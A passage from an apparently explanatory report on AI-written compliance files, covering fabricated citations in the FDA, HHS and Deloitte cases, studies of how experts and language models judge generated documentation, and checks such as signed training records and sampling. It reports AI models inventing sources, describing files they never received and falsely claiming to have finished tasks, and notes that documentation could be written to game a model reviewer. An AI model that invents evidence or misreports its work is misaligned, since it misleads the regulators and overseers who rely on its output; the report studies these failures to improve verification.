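The best-documented errors are references to publications that don't exist, references to real publications that don't support the claims made, and a legal requirement that a company missed because it relied on AI. Someone outside the organisation noticed the error in each case. None of the documents was an AI Act file, since providers don't have to produce those until December 2027.

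### A drug maker that relied on AI agents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company, made homeopathic drugs, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected its plant in October 2025. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company told the investigators that it had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. The company hadn't reviewed these documents as the rules require, and the FDA treats this as a violation in itself.

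The company had also sold its drugs without process validation, which means collecting evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product to specification. When the investigators pointed this out, the company said it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent "never told" it.

The only source for this is the company, which had an obvious interest in blaming the software. But someone who didn't know the rule couldn't have found the gap by reading the generated documents. The investigators found it because they knew what the law required and looked for evidence of it.

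The FDA doesn't identify any false sentence in the generated documents. Most of the other violations have no clear connection with AI. The investigators saw insects and filth in the plant, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. Better paperwork wouldn't have made those products safe. The letter is good evidence that a company relied on unreviewed AI output instead of learning the rules, but it's little evidence of how accurate that output was.

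The company stopped making drugs. If it resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear the AI's output. The FDA also asked how the company would verify the products already on sale. According to the trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist, this is probably the first time the FDA has cited misuse of AI as a breach of manufacturing rules in an enforcement action.

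### Seven citations in a US health policy

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Two funding notices required every programme to teach "body literacy", or how the body works when it is healthy, and cited seven articles on the subject.

Two counties and several health and education groups sued. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the articles and reported in a sworn declaration that she could not find five of the seven as cited. Two appeared to be "completely made up", and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals.

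Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes two of the real articles that HHS may have meant. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex. The other reviewed family planning methods, but HHS cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. Correcting the journal names would not have made these articles support the claims.

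In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper relied on the declaration and called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". This is an inference from the kind of error, and the judge made no finding about who or what wrote the notices. HHS did not answer a request for comment from The Washington Post, according to HealthDay (2026).

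*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) temporarily barred HHS from implementing the policy, to the extent set out in the opinion. The citations were only part of the reason, as the judge also found several of the conditions too vague and thought HHS had probably ignored evidence against its approach. The ruling didn't restore grants that HHS had already cancelled, because another court probably has to decide that question, as Education Week (2026) reported. The parties were still filing documents in mid-September, according to Georgetown Law's case list (2026), so this isn't a final judgment.

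By law, most of the programme's money must go to projects that repeat approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". HHS itself had noted that there were almost no standards for teaching body literacy. Crosscheck argues that the bad citations appeared where the law required evidence but none existed. Seven citations on a single topic can't establish a pattern, but the explanation is plausible. Unsupported statements in the model cards discussed earlier were similarly most common in fields for which the sources contained little information.

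### Deloitte's report on a penalty system

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte had to check whether the computer system behind it matched the law and the department's policy. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long.

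Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it was "full of fabricated references", as Fortune (2025) reported, and alerted the media. On 22 August, a journalist sent the department a list of errors. The department's deputy secretary, Rishniw (2025), in *Urgent response requested*, forwarded the list to Deloitte and asked for an answer that day. It included:

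- two books that the named author, Lisa Burton Crawford, confirmed didn't exist, one of them cited on five different pages
- a law journal article that also seemed not to exist
- a real article by Terry Carney with the wrong title, cited in support of a recommendation about software design, although it argued against excessive conditions on welfare

The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Fortune.

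Deloitte (2025) explained how this had happened in a letter to Australia's finance department. The employment department had agreed that a language model could be used to help analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also asked language models to shorten a court case summary and to complete and format draft citations. They supplied the complete list of sources for the citations.

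If this account is right, access to the correct sources didn't prevent the errors. Nobody asked the models to find new evidence, but they still introduced non-existent books into the report while formatting references, a task that a provider might consider too minor to check. Deloitte's in-house tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and newer models would probably make this mistake less often.

Deloitte's two accounts of its checking are hard to reconcile. In the September letter, it wrote that staff had reviewed the models' output in line with their training and company policy, and had corrected some errors but missed others. In October, the firm's chief executive wrote in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Staff may have done a review that fell short of the required one. Someone who read only the September letter would have concluded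 that the firm followed its procedure and was unlucky.

In the September letter, Deloitte also told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors. Rishniw replied that Deloitte had never told the department that generative AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to correct the statement and to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's original value. The department later confirmed the refund.

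Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. Deloitte's covering letter lists more, including a revised summary of the court case. The new version also disclosed the use of AI to analyse code, which the department had approved. The letter doesn't mention adding a disclosure about the citation tools, even though they had caused the errors.

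Deloitte maintains that its findings and recommendations still stand. That may be true, since much of the work concerned computer code rather than legal scholarship. But readers now have to take more of the report on trust, even though the department paid for an independent review to avoid having to do so.

Although neither the HHS notices nor Deloitte's report is a safety file for an AI system (Deloitte's did assess an automated system), they are relevant because citing a journal article is much like citing a test report. In both cases, the writer claims that evidence exists elsewhere and supports the statement. But anyone can look for a published article, while only people with access to the provider's records can look for an internal test report. An academic who happened to know the field could expose Deloitte's errors, but a hiring tool's technical documentation will usually never reach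 such a reader.

The known cases are a skewed sample. They contain many false citations partly because outsiders can check citations easily. Invented test results may be rarer, or just harder to discover.

### Describing files that never arrived

A language model can also write about evidence it never received. An upload may fail, a scanned report may contain no readable text, or the software may cut off a long file. The model may then write a summary based on the request, the file name and its general knowledge. If a provider uploads a scanned report called "bias test, final", a model could write a believable account of a bias test without having read any of the report.

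OpenAI ran a similar test by asking models about images it had removed from the questions. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The essay names the language model Claude as its author, so it is itself a generated document, and a provider should check the figures in OpenAI's own publications before relying on them.

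The test used missing images, so the rate for missing documents could differ. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better or worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes rerunning the company's deception tests on a later model. Progress hasn't been steady, though. Hetzscholdt also cites an outside test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts. This is at least as worrying for safety documentation, because a false claim to have finished a task could become a false record of a test.

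OpenAI's explanation is that training and testing often reward guessing. The essay gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking based only on right answers would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. A provider rewards guessing in the same way if it judges a documentation tool by how many fields it fills. It would do better to accept "no test report received" as a correct answer and to have ordinary software record which files and pages reached the model.

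### Seven ways a file can be wrong

The table applies these failures, and others from earlier sections, to an imagined file for a CV-ranking tool.

| Failure | Example | Check that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented source | The file cites a fairness test report that doesn't exist | Ask for the report and confirm its date and origin |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | A report on office applicants is cited for accuracy on warehouse applicants | Read the cited passage beside the claim |
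| Template text passed off as fact | "A diverse team screened the data for bias" comes from the blank template | Compare the file with the template, then ask who did the screening and when |
| Omission | The file leaves out a failed test for age bias | Start from the log of all test runs and look for each one in the file |
| Outdated content | The shortlisting rates come from a model that the provider has since replaced | Compare the model's hash in the test record with the hash of the version on sale |
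| False trace link | The control that removes names links to a test of the login page | Switch off name removal and rerun the linked test, which should now fail |
| Procedure described but not followed | "Managers read every application before rejecting it" | Compare the rule with the log of opened applications |

Most of these checks start outside the file, and the check for omissions has to.

Correctly copied content can also become outdated when its source is revised. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised the published scores of its GPT-6 Astra model on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. Nothing suggests that a language model caused this error. But if another company had copied the old scores into its technical documentation, they would have stayed there until someone checked the source again. OpenAI's dated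 change log makes that check easy.

### What automation changes

People make all seven of these mistakes too, including the copied risk warnings, missing trace links and barely read job applications described earlier. Broken references are common enough without AI. According to HealthDay, the Washington Post found that at least 21 of the 522 footnotes in a 2025 White House report on children's health led to dead pages, although the report also cited nonexistent studies that may have come from AI.

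Language models probably differ most from people in how they invent sources. A person who makes up a book normally knows it, but a language model can make one up while formatting a list, and the employee who asked for the formatting may not realize it.

Software also produces text much faster than people can check it. Suppose a file contains 300 factual statements and each takes five minutes to compare with its source. Checking the file takes 25 hours, whether an engineer wrote it in a month or a language model wrote it in ten minutes. A provider that goes from two files a year to twenty needs 500 hours of checking instead of 50. If the provider doesn't pay for the extra time, it will check a smaller share of the statements it signs.

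Generated text also tends to look complete, even where an engineer would have left a blank. The false references in Deloitte's report, for example, listed a real author, a real publisher and exact page numbers.

One mistake can spread to many files. If a template contains a false sentence about bias testing and a provider uses it for 40 products, all 40 files will be wrong. Comparing the files won't reveal the error, because they all contain it. A reviewer can find it by checking the sentence against the evidence for one product, but then has to find the other copies. That is easy if the provider has recorded which template and which model produced each passage. Otherwise someone has to search all 40 files, and the language model may have worded the sentence differently in each.

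## Can a reviewer detect a false document by reading it?

A reviewer can tell by reading a document whether it contradicts itself or omits something the law requires, but not whether a well-described test took place. When a small language model wrote technical documentation for AI systems that didn't exist, legal experts mostly found it plausible.

Careful reading still catches some errors. If a file reports that a CV-ranking tool was 87.3% accurate on 40 test applications, the figure must be wrong, because 34 correct answers would make 85% and 35 would make 87.5%. But a provider can use software to check the arithmetic before submitting the file, and the corrected figure could still come from a test that nobody ran.

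### Documentation for systems that don't exist

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) wanted sample technical documentation for *AIReg-Bench*, which tests whether language models can assess compliance with the AI Act. Providers have published almost no real documentation, and paying experts to write some would have cost too much, so the researchers generated it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model they chose partly for its price.

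The model worked in three steps:

1. It invented an AI system for one of eight high-risk uses, such as hiring, exam proctoring or credit scoring.
2. It planned whether and how that system would breach one of five articles of the Act. These cover risk management, data, logging, human oversight, and accuracy and security.
3. It wrote an excerpt of documentation from the viewpoint of a provider trying to show compliance with that article.

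This produced 120 excerpts, three for each combination of use and article. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

Six people with legal training reviewed the excerpts, with three reviewers per excerpt. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely each excerpt was to be realistic, logically consistent and similar to what a large company in Europe might give its assessor. The median rating was 4, meaning a high probability.

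Plausible text is therefore no evidence that a system, a test or a risk control exists. An excerpt about a hiring tool could describe a bias test in convincing detail even if the tool did not exist.

With short prompts, the model wrote breaches that were "exceedingly obvious, superficial, and unrealistic". The researchers got convincing results after improving the prompts with help from some of the legal experts. A provider's staff could do the same, probably more easily, because they would have a real product to describe.

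However, the experts knew their task was to rate plausibility, and nobody asked them to pick out invented files from a mixture of real and invented ones, so the rating of 4 isn't a detection rate. A reviewer who suspected fraud would probably read more sceptically. Some of the experts were still students, and the experts who had helped improve the prompts may have rated the results generously.

Few of the reviewers probably had a real Annex IV file for comparison. Each excerpt also covered only one article, so there was little room for the contradictions that might appear between chapters of a complete file. An experienced auditor with a full file might do better.

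### How much should a good paragraph count?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a reviewer can learn from a convincing description of a test:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(description | test ran) / P(description | no test)

Suppose nine in ten providers of hiring tools test for bias, so the odds that a given provider did are 9 to 1 before the reviewer opens the file. Every provider that ran the test describes it convincingly. Of those that didn't, only half can make up a convincing description, because doing so takes time and expertise. A convincing description then raises the odds to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

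If every provider has a language model that can write the description, the two probabilities in the formula become equal. The odds stay at 9 to 1, and the reviewer learns nothing from the paragraph's quality. A blank section would still be informative, because a provider that had run the test would have no reason to leave it blank.

These numbers are invented, and the loss is smaller if language models still make mistakes that a reviewer can detect. Recognising that a language model wrote the text doesn't help much either, because an honest provider can use one to describe a real test and a dishonest employee can invent a test without one.

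### Experts who read a completed file

In an earlier study by Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), *Simplifying software compliance*, legal experts reviewed whole files. The researchers turned a draft of the AI Act into 65 yes-or-no questions about what technical documentation should contain. They then used tutorials that IBM had published with its open-source software to compile files for two systems, one that approves credit and one that estimates medical costs.

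About half of the required information was missing, so the researchers used an AI tool to find the gaps and then filled them. For example, the tutorials contained nothing about human oversight, so the researchers wrote paragraphs describing several layers of it. The credit file grew from 10 pages to 21 and came to include an EU declaration of conformity, the document in which a provider states that its system complies, although the system was a prototype built for the study.

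Three legal experts then reviewed the files, spending about 90 minutes on each. A majority answered yes to 61 of the 65 questions about the credit system and to 53 of the 65 about the medical one.

The experts were asked to check whether the files contained certain information, and mostly the files did. Nobody asked them to find out whether a loan officer had ever overruled the credit system, so they weren't careless. But an authority that used a similar checklist would also approve the oversight section without learning whether the oversight existed.

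Sovrano and colleagues also found that the experts agreed with each other more often when the text had a higher DoX score, which measures how deeply a text explains things. "We use a bias-correction algorithm" would score low. Adding that the algorithm compares the training data with several other datasets to keep predictions fair would raise the score.

They recommend adding such explanations to avoid disagreements with auditors. This is reasonable advice for an honest provider, but a language model can add the explanation without anyone changing the algorithm, and neither version of the sentence comes with a test result.

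### Language models as assessors

Marino and colleagues had their legal experts rate each excerpt a second time, scoring from 1 to 5 how likely the system was to comply with the relevant article. Ten language models then did the same task with similar instructions.

The researchers compared each model's scores with the median of the three experts' scores, using a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement described earlier for objections to safety arguments. In this version, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one, and a gap of four points counts 16 times as much.

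| Model | Maker | Weighted kappa | Average difference from the experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.863 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.849 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.829 | +0.242 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.775 | +0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 0.772 | −0.150 |
| Grok 3 mini | xAI | 0.730 | +0.492 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 0.729 | −0.108 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.723 | −0.192 |
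| Gemma 3 | Google | 0.696 | +0.258 |
| o3 mini | OpenAI | 0.624 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. A positive number in the last column means that the model was more lenient than the experts. The most lenient model, o3 mini, scored above the experts' median in 54.2% of excerpts and below it in only 1.7%. A provider that wanted a favourable assessment could choose a lenient model as its assessor. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but worsened its scores on the other measures.

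The experts' agreement with each other was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. This measure compares how much people disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 0.651 means the experts' disagreement was about 35% of what random scoring would produce. One of the six experts was consistently strict and another consistently lenient, and leaving both out would have raised alpha to 0.786.

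The figures 0.863 and 0.651 come from different measures, so they do not show that Gemini was better than the experts at interpreting the law. The median also hides disagreement among the experts. One credit-scoring excerpt got scores of 1, 5 and 5 for risk management, so its median was 5. A model that also gave it 5 would have matched the median exactly, even though one expert thought compliance was very unlikely.

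The models and the experts also compared the text only with the law, not with a real system. The experts gave 111 of their 360 scores as a 5, meaning a very high probability of compliance, to systems that didn't exist. Those scores were reasonable answers to the question the researchers had asked. The high kappa suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro assesses documentation much as these experts do, but it isn't evidence that the model would notice an invented test. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could write their documentation to "game" a model that assesses it.

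### When nearly everything passes

Sovrano and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and a tool called DoXpert on their 65 questions. DoXpert finds the paragraphs most similar to each question, then has ChatGPT 4 answer from those paragraphs alone and cite them. The table gives the share of questions each tool got right, first on the incomplete drafts and then on the completed files. The researchers supplied the right answers for the drafts, and the majority of the legal experts did so for the completed files.

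| Tool | Credit draft | Medical draft | Completed credit file | Completed medical file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers yes | 50.8% | 46.2% | 93.9% | 81.5% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 50.8% | 47.7% | 90.8% | 83.1% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 70.8% | 69.2% | 53.8% | 47.7% |
| DoXpert | 83.1% | 81.5% | 96.9% | 84.6% |

DoXpert was fairly good at finding gaps in the drafts. ChatGPT 3.5 was useless for this because it reported that almost everything it was asked to find was present. When asked for evidence of a risk management system, it cited a "thorough overview" of one in a draft that never mentioned it.

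DoXpert also agreed most closely with the experts on the completed files, but a program that always answered yes would have agreed with them on only two fewer of the 65 questions for each file. These results are therefore weak evidence that DoXpert can judge a finished file, the kind a regulator would receive.

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, November 2026) had the same problem with much newer models. The study evaluated TERE4AI, a tool that reads a system's documentation and lists what the AI Act requires of that system. It was tested on two open-source systems, one that ranks CVs and one that outlines body structures in medical scans. GPT-6 Astra wrote 250 requirements, and five experts in AI ethics, who weren't lawyers, rated a sample of 37.

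A majority of the experts gave each of the 37 requirements high marks for correctness and completeness. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the majority every time, as would a judge that automatically gave every requirement a high mark. Such a judge would also have matched the majority more often than Claude on whether the requirements were clear (35 out of 37, against 31) and specific to the system (36 out of 36, against 30).

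TERE4AI keeps a fact about the system only if it can find the supporting quotation in the documentation. This is a sensible way to prevent the language model from making up facts, but a false sentence in the documentation would still pass, with an accurate quotation attached, because the tool never reads the code.

The experts didn't read the code either, although five of the 18 sampled requirements for the CV tool named particular code files. A sixth expert, whose incomplete ratings the researchers left out of the main results, pointed out that it was impossible to know what those files contained.

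A useful test of a human or machine reviewer needs many false documents. As in the oversight tests described earlier, researchers should report both the share of false documents caught and the share of accurate documents wrongly rejected.

### Reviewing safety cases

A safety case should be easier to review than ordinary prose, because it shows which evidence is meant to support each claim. In *LLMs as Judges* (November 2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tested four language models on published safety cases for four systems, which were a lane management system for cars, Baidu Apollo's prediction software, an infusion pump and a messaging server.

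The models judged whether each case clearly connected its evidence to its claims, followed the rules for structure, used complete and unambiguous wording, and made an argument that withstood objections. The researchers used three kinds of prompt and ran each one five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

Each model also scored the safety cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The models rarely gave the same case the same score, although their average scores were all near the middle of the scale, from 2.5 to 3.75. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, so the scores matched about as often as they would have by chance. A provider could get a better or worse score just by changing the model.

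The written comments were more useful than the scores. In the infusion pump's case, no evidence supported the claim that the developers had dealt with the risk of giving too much medicine. DeepSeek-R1's comments identified this gap and suggested adding test results. Gemini 2.0 Flash's comments also identified it, but they included an incorrect objection that a claim about giving too little medicine had no evidence. The two claims had the same label, which seems to have caused the error.

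All four models missed some unsupported claims and reported some problems that didn't exist. The study couldn't measure how often this happened because it had no agreed list of flaws to check the reviews against. Instead, after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague, one researcher rated all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were. DeepSeek-R1 did best when its prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example.

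The models often objected to evidence that was in outside documents, which the researchers hadn't been able to give them. Yu and colleagues consider these objections unhelpful because the developers already have the documents. But an outside reviewer may not have them. For that reviewer, a comment that the test report wasn't supplied could be the most valuable one in the review, because it is a reason to ask for the report.

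### Regulators' own assistants

Some notified bodies already use language models to help them read files, and regulators are starting to do the same. The FDA launched an assistant called Elsa in June 2025. According to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026), its tasks included summarising reports of side effects, comparing product labels and reviewing plans for clinical trials. The FDA said more than 70% of its staff had used Elsa by December. The agency was then introducing AI agents for more complex work, including reviewing products before sale and validating those reviews.

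Athni reports that early versions of Elsa made up studies and misrepresented research. Fierce Biotech's *FDA adopts agentic artificial intelligence in latest push* mentions reports that they summarised information about approved products inaccurately. The FDA later replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, so these reports may not describe the current version well. Athni gives no error rate for any version.

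A summary can also mislead a regulator when the provider's document is accurate. If a pump maker reports that its engineers tested the alarm only at 60 ml an hour, and the assistant shortens this to "the alarm passed its tests", the reviewer has no reason to ask about slower infusions.

In May 2026, the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 data systems. The FDA says staff can now ask questions about submissions without uploading each document. Athni warns that a mistake in finding or combining data could now spread through the whole review, and that reviewers who rely on the assistant may lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. The FDA may also have too few people to check the assistant's output, since its parent department dismissed about 3,500 of the agency's employees in April 2025 before rehiring some.

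But the connection to other data could also make false documents easier to detect. In Athni's example, someone reviewing a new surgical implant could search earlier submissions, clinical evidence and reports of harm from related devices all at once. If a manufacturer claims that a problem has never occurred, but the reports of harm include 12 cases, the reviewer has found a contradiction they could not have found by reading the file alone. This seems a better use of a language model than summarising, provided that the reviewer reads the 12 reports.

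Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior FDA officials has made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

### What if similar models write and review the file?

A reviewing model may accept a mistake because it would have made the same one. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues therefore chose writing and reviewing models from different companies, citing earlier research which found that a model can give inflated ratings when it is similar to the writer.

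The AIReg-Bench scores allow a rough check of whether models are more lenient towards text written by a model from the same company, although Marino and colleagues don't analyse them this way. An OpenAI model wrote the excerpts. Two of OpenAI's other models, o3 mini and GPT-4o, were more lenient than the experts, but GPT-5 and o3 were slightly stricter. Grok 3 mini, from xAI, was about as lenient as GPT-4o. Coming from the same company as the model that wrote the excerpts therefore doesn't predict leniency in this small set. The scores measure opinions about compliance, so they don't show whether related models overlook the same factual errors.

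A second reviewing model helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose a file contains 100 false statements and each of two models misses 20 of them. If their misses are unrelated, both models will miss only about 4 statements (20% of 20). If they miss exactly the same ones, all 20 remain and the second review adds nothing. Most pairs of models are probably somewhere in between.

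Using a different company's model might therefore help catch misreadings, such as confusing two claims that have the same label, but it wouldn't reveal that a well-described test never took place, because neither model would have the test log.

Automated review could make such a file more convincing. In the pump example, DeepSeek-R1 suggested adding test results to support the claim about overdoses. An engineer would have to run the tests or find the report. A language model assigned to resolve every comment could instead write a description of the tests, and the reviewing model might then approve the claim. The provider could truthfully tell a regulator that it had revised the file after an automated review found a gap, even though nobody had tested the pump.

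## Which checks would justify trust in a generated document?

A reviewer can reasonably rely on a generated document after checking enough of its claims against outside evidence. Some checks take minutes, while others require access to the provider's staff or the system itself. The number of checks needed depends on how many errors the document contains. If 8 of its 400 claims are false, a reviewer who picks claims at random must check about 125 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim.

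### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

Take again the claim that a CV-ranking tool shortlists women and men at similar rates, 21.2% and 21.8%.

| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the link to the evidence record | A claim with no record behind it | The record may be false or may not support the claim |
| Verify the record's signature and time stamp | A change to the record after someone signed it | The record may have been false from the start |
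| Recompute the rates from the stored results | Errors in copying or arithmetic | The stored results may be invented or come from another version |
| Rerun the test independently | An invented result | It may be the wrong test |
| Interview staff and visit the site | A procedure that exists only on paper | Staff may have prepared their answers |
| Test the system directly with new inputs | A claim that the system's behaviour contradicts | The system may behave differently on other inputs |

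To recompute the rates, the reviewer needs the tool's decision on every test application and has to determine which rows count as women. Determining this would have exposed the faulty "gender ratio" in the credit-scoring example.

In an independent rerun, the reviewer puts the same applications through the released model and should get nearly the same rates. New applications could also reveal that the provider's test set was unusually easy. If the provider's own engineer reruns a script that contains a mistake, it will produce the same wrong figure.

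Interviews are better for finding out whether people follow a procedure. For example, a reviewer could ask a hiring manager to show the last rejected application they reopened. That request is harder to prepare for than a question about the procedure.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of companies that build the most capable AI. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and less at higher levels, where they see more of its internal records and models and interview its staff. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

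Direct access to the system is the best way to test claims about its behaviour, but it reveals little about where the training data came from, so a reviewer with access still needs the less demanding checks.

The AI Act gives outsiders access to a system's trained model or source code only as a last resort. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII* text, a notified body can demand more evidence, visit the provider's premises and require further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. According to the Commission's *Article 74* page, market surveillance authorities must meet a similar condition to see source code.

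For hiring and credit-scoring tools, no notified body has to examine the documentation before sale, so the stronger checks depend on the provider's own reviewers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that internal auditors can offer only limited assurance if they have less than a minimum level of access.

### What a signature proves

To sign a record digitally, software calculates the record's hash and combines it with a secret key that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* (2017), this check gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has changed it since. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, by Chen, Moody and colleagues, adds that the signer can't easily deny the signature later.

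A time stamp from an independent service shows that the record existed by a certain date. This could help a provider prove that it set its fairness threshold before it ran the test.

A signature doesn't show that a record is true. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), a web standard for signed claims, states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". If an employee invents a bias test and signs the report, the signature will be valid, though it will at least give an investigator a name. If software signs every record automatically, the signature shows which key signed the record but not that anyone read it.

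### Signed training records

Signatures are more useful when software creates them during training, because there is less time for anyone to alter the records first. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system from Intel Labs that does this:

1. Software hashes every file that goes into a training step and every file that comes out.
2. The step runs in a sealed area of the processor, which even the computer's operator should be unable to tamper with.
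3. The software signs a record of the step with a key generated in that area.
4. Each record includes the hashes of the records behind its inputs, so the records form a chain from the raw data to the finished model.
5. The records go into a log that accepts additions but exposes any deletion or change.

In preliminary tests, this slowed training by less than 8%. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it only while adapting two existing language models to new tasks. The graphics chips that train most large models also still had limited support for sealed computing.

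*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks signed claims about a model before a company uses it. The claims cover the data versions, code, software packages, settings and training logs, and they include the model's hash so that nobody can attach them to a different model. If evidence is missing, the gate can hold the model back until someone investigates. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate, and they acknowledge that signatures can't rule out harmful behaviour hidden in the model.

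A provider could keep any claim without a valid record out of the document until a person has dealt with it.

An auditor can also check a sample of the training itself. In AFTUNE, a system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider commits to its records of the computation and the auditor then spot-checks parts of it. But *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. In the German Credit example, every signature could be valid and the original column still wouldn't contain the borrowers' sex.

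### Testing a model without seeing it

Providers often refuse to hand over a model because it is valuable or because it could reveal personal data. One way around this is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone check that the result of a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers that went into it.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) applies this to credit scoring. A lender proves that a score came from its approved model and approved input data without showing the auditor the model's parameters. For a small neural network built for the German Credit data, producing a proof took about 0.74 seconds and checking it took 0.15 seconds. Image models with up to 3.5 million parameters took just under 8 seconds, but these are still tiny compared with current language models.

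The auditor no longer has to trust the lender's word about the calculation, but must trust the cryptography and the link between the proof and the model's files. The lender could also prove things about one model and use another with customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose cars ran differently during emissions tests. To rule this out, the auditor would need separate evidence of which model is running. The auditor would still have to decide whether the proven fact satisfies the law.

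In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run audits on sealed hardware. The provider loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads an encrypted test, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test and signs a result that identifies the exact model and test by their hashes. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

Running the model in a sealed area of the processor was expensive in the prototype, which used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In their summary, Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of running it on a graphics chip, but their price table implies about 48 times ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, against $0.12). The lower figure matches the cost of using an ordinary processor without the sealed area. The researchers expect a production version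 to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use. Everyone involved would also have to trust the hardware's maker.

### How many claims to check

Suppose a file contains 400 claims and 8 are false. This 2% rate is realistic for a good drafting tool. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports on AI-drafted credit memos at a global bank, where graders found 1.6% of sentences unsupported with one model and 3.2% with another. The bank didn't record how many sentences the graders checked.

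A reviewer checks 50 claims at random, leaving 350 unchecked. The chance that a given false claim is among those 350 is 350/400. If it is, the chance for the next false claim is 349/399, and so on for all 8:

P(miss all 8) = 350/400 × 349/399 × 348/398 × … × 343/393 ≈ 0.34

So about a third of the time, the reviewer would find nothing wrong. The table shows the same calculation for larger samples, assuming each check takes five minutes.

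| Claims checked | Chance of missing all 8 | False claims found on average | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 34.0% | 1 | 4 hours |
| 100 | 9.8% | 2 | 8 hours |
| 125 | 4.8% | 2.5 | 10 hours |
| 200 | 0.4% | 4 | 17 hours |
| 400 | 0% | 8 | 33 hours |

A reviewer would have to check at least 124 claims to bring the chance of missing every false one below 5%. Even then, the reviewer would find only two or three of the false claims on average, and correcting those would leave five or six in the file. A sample is therefore useful for deciding whether to accept a file or send it back, but not for removing all its errors.

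Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much a clean sample should reassure a reviewer:

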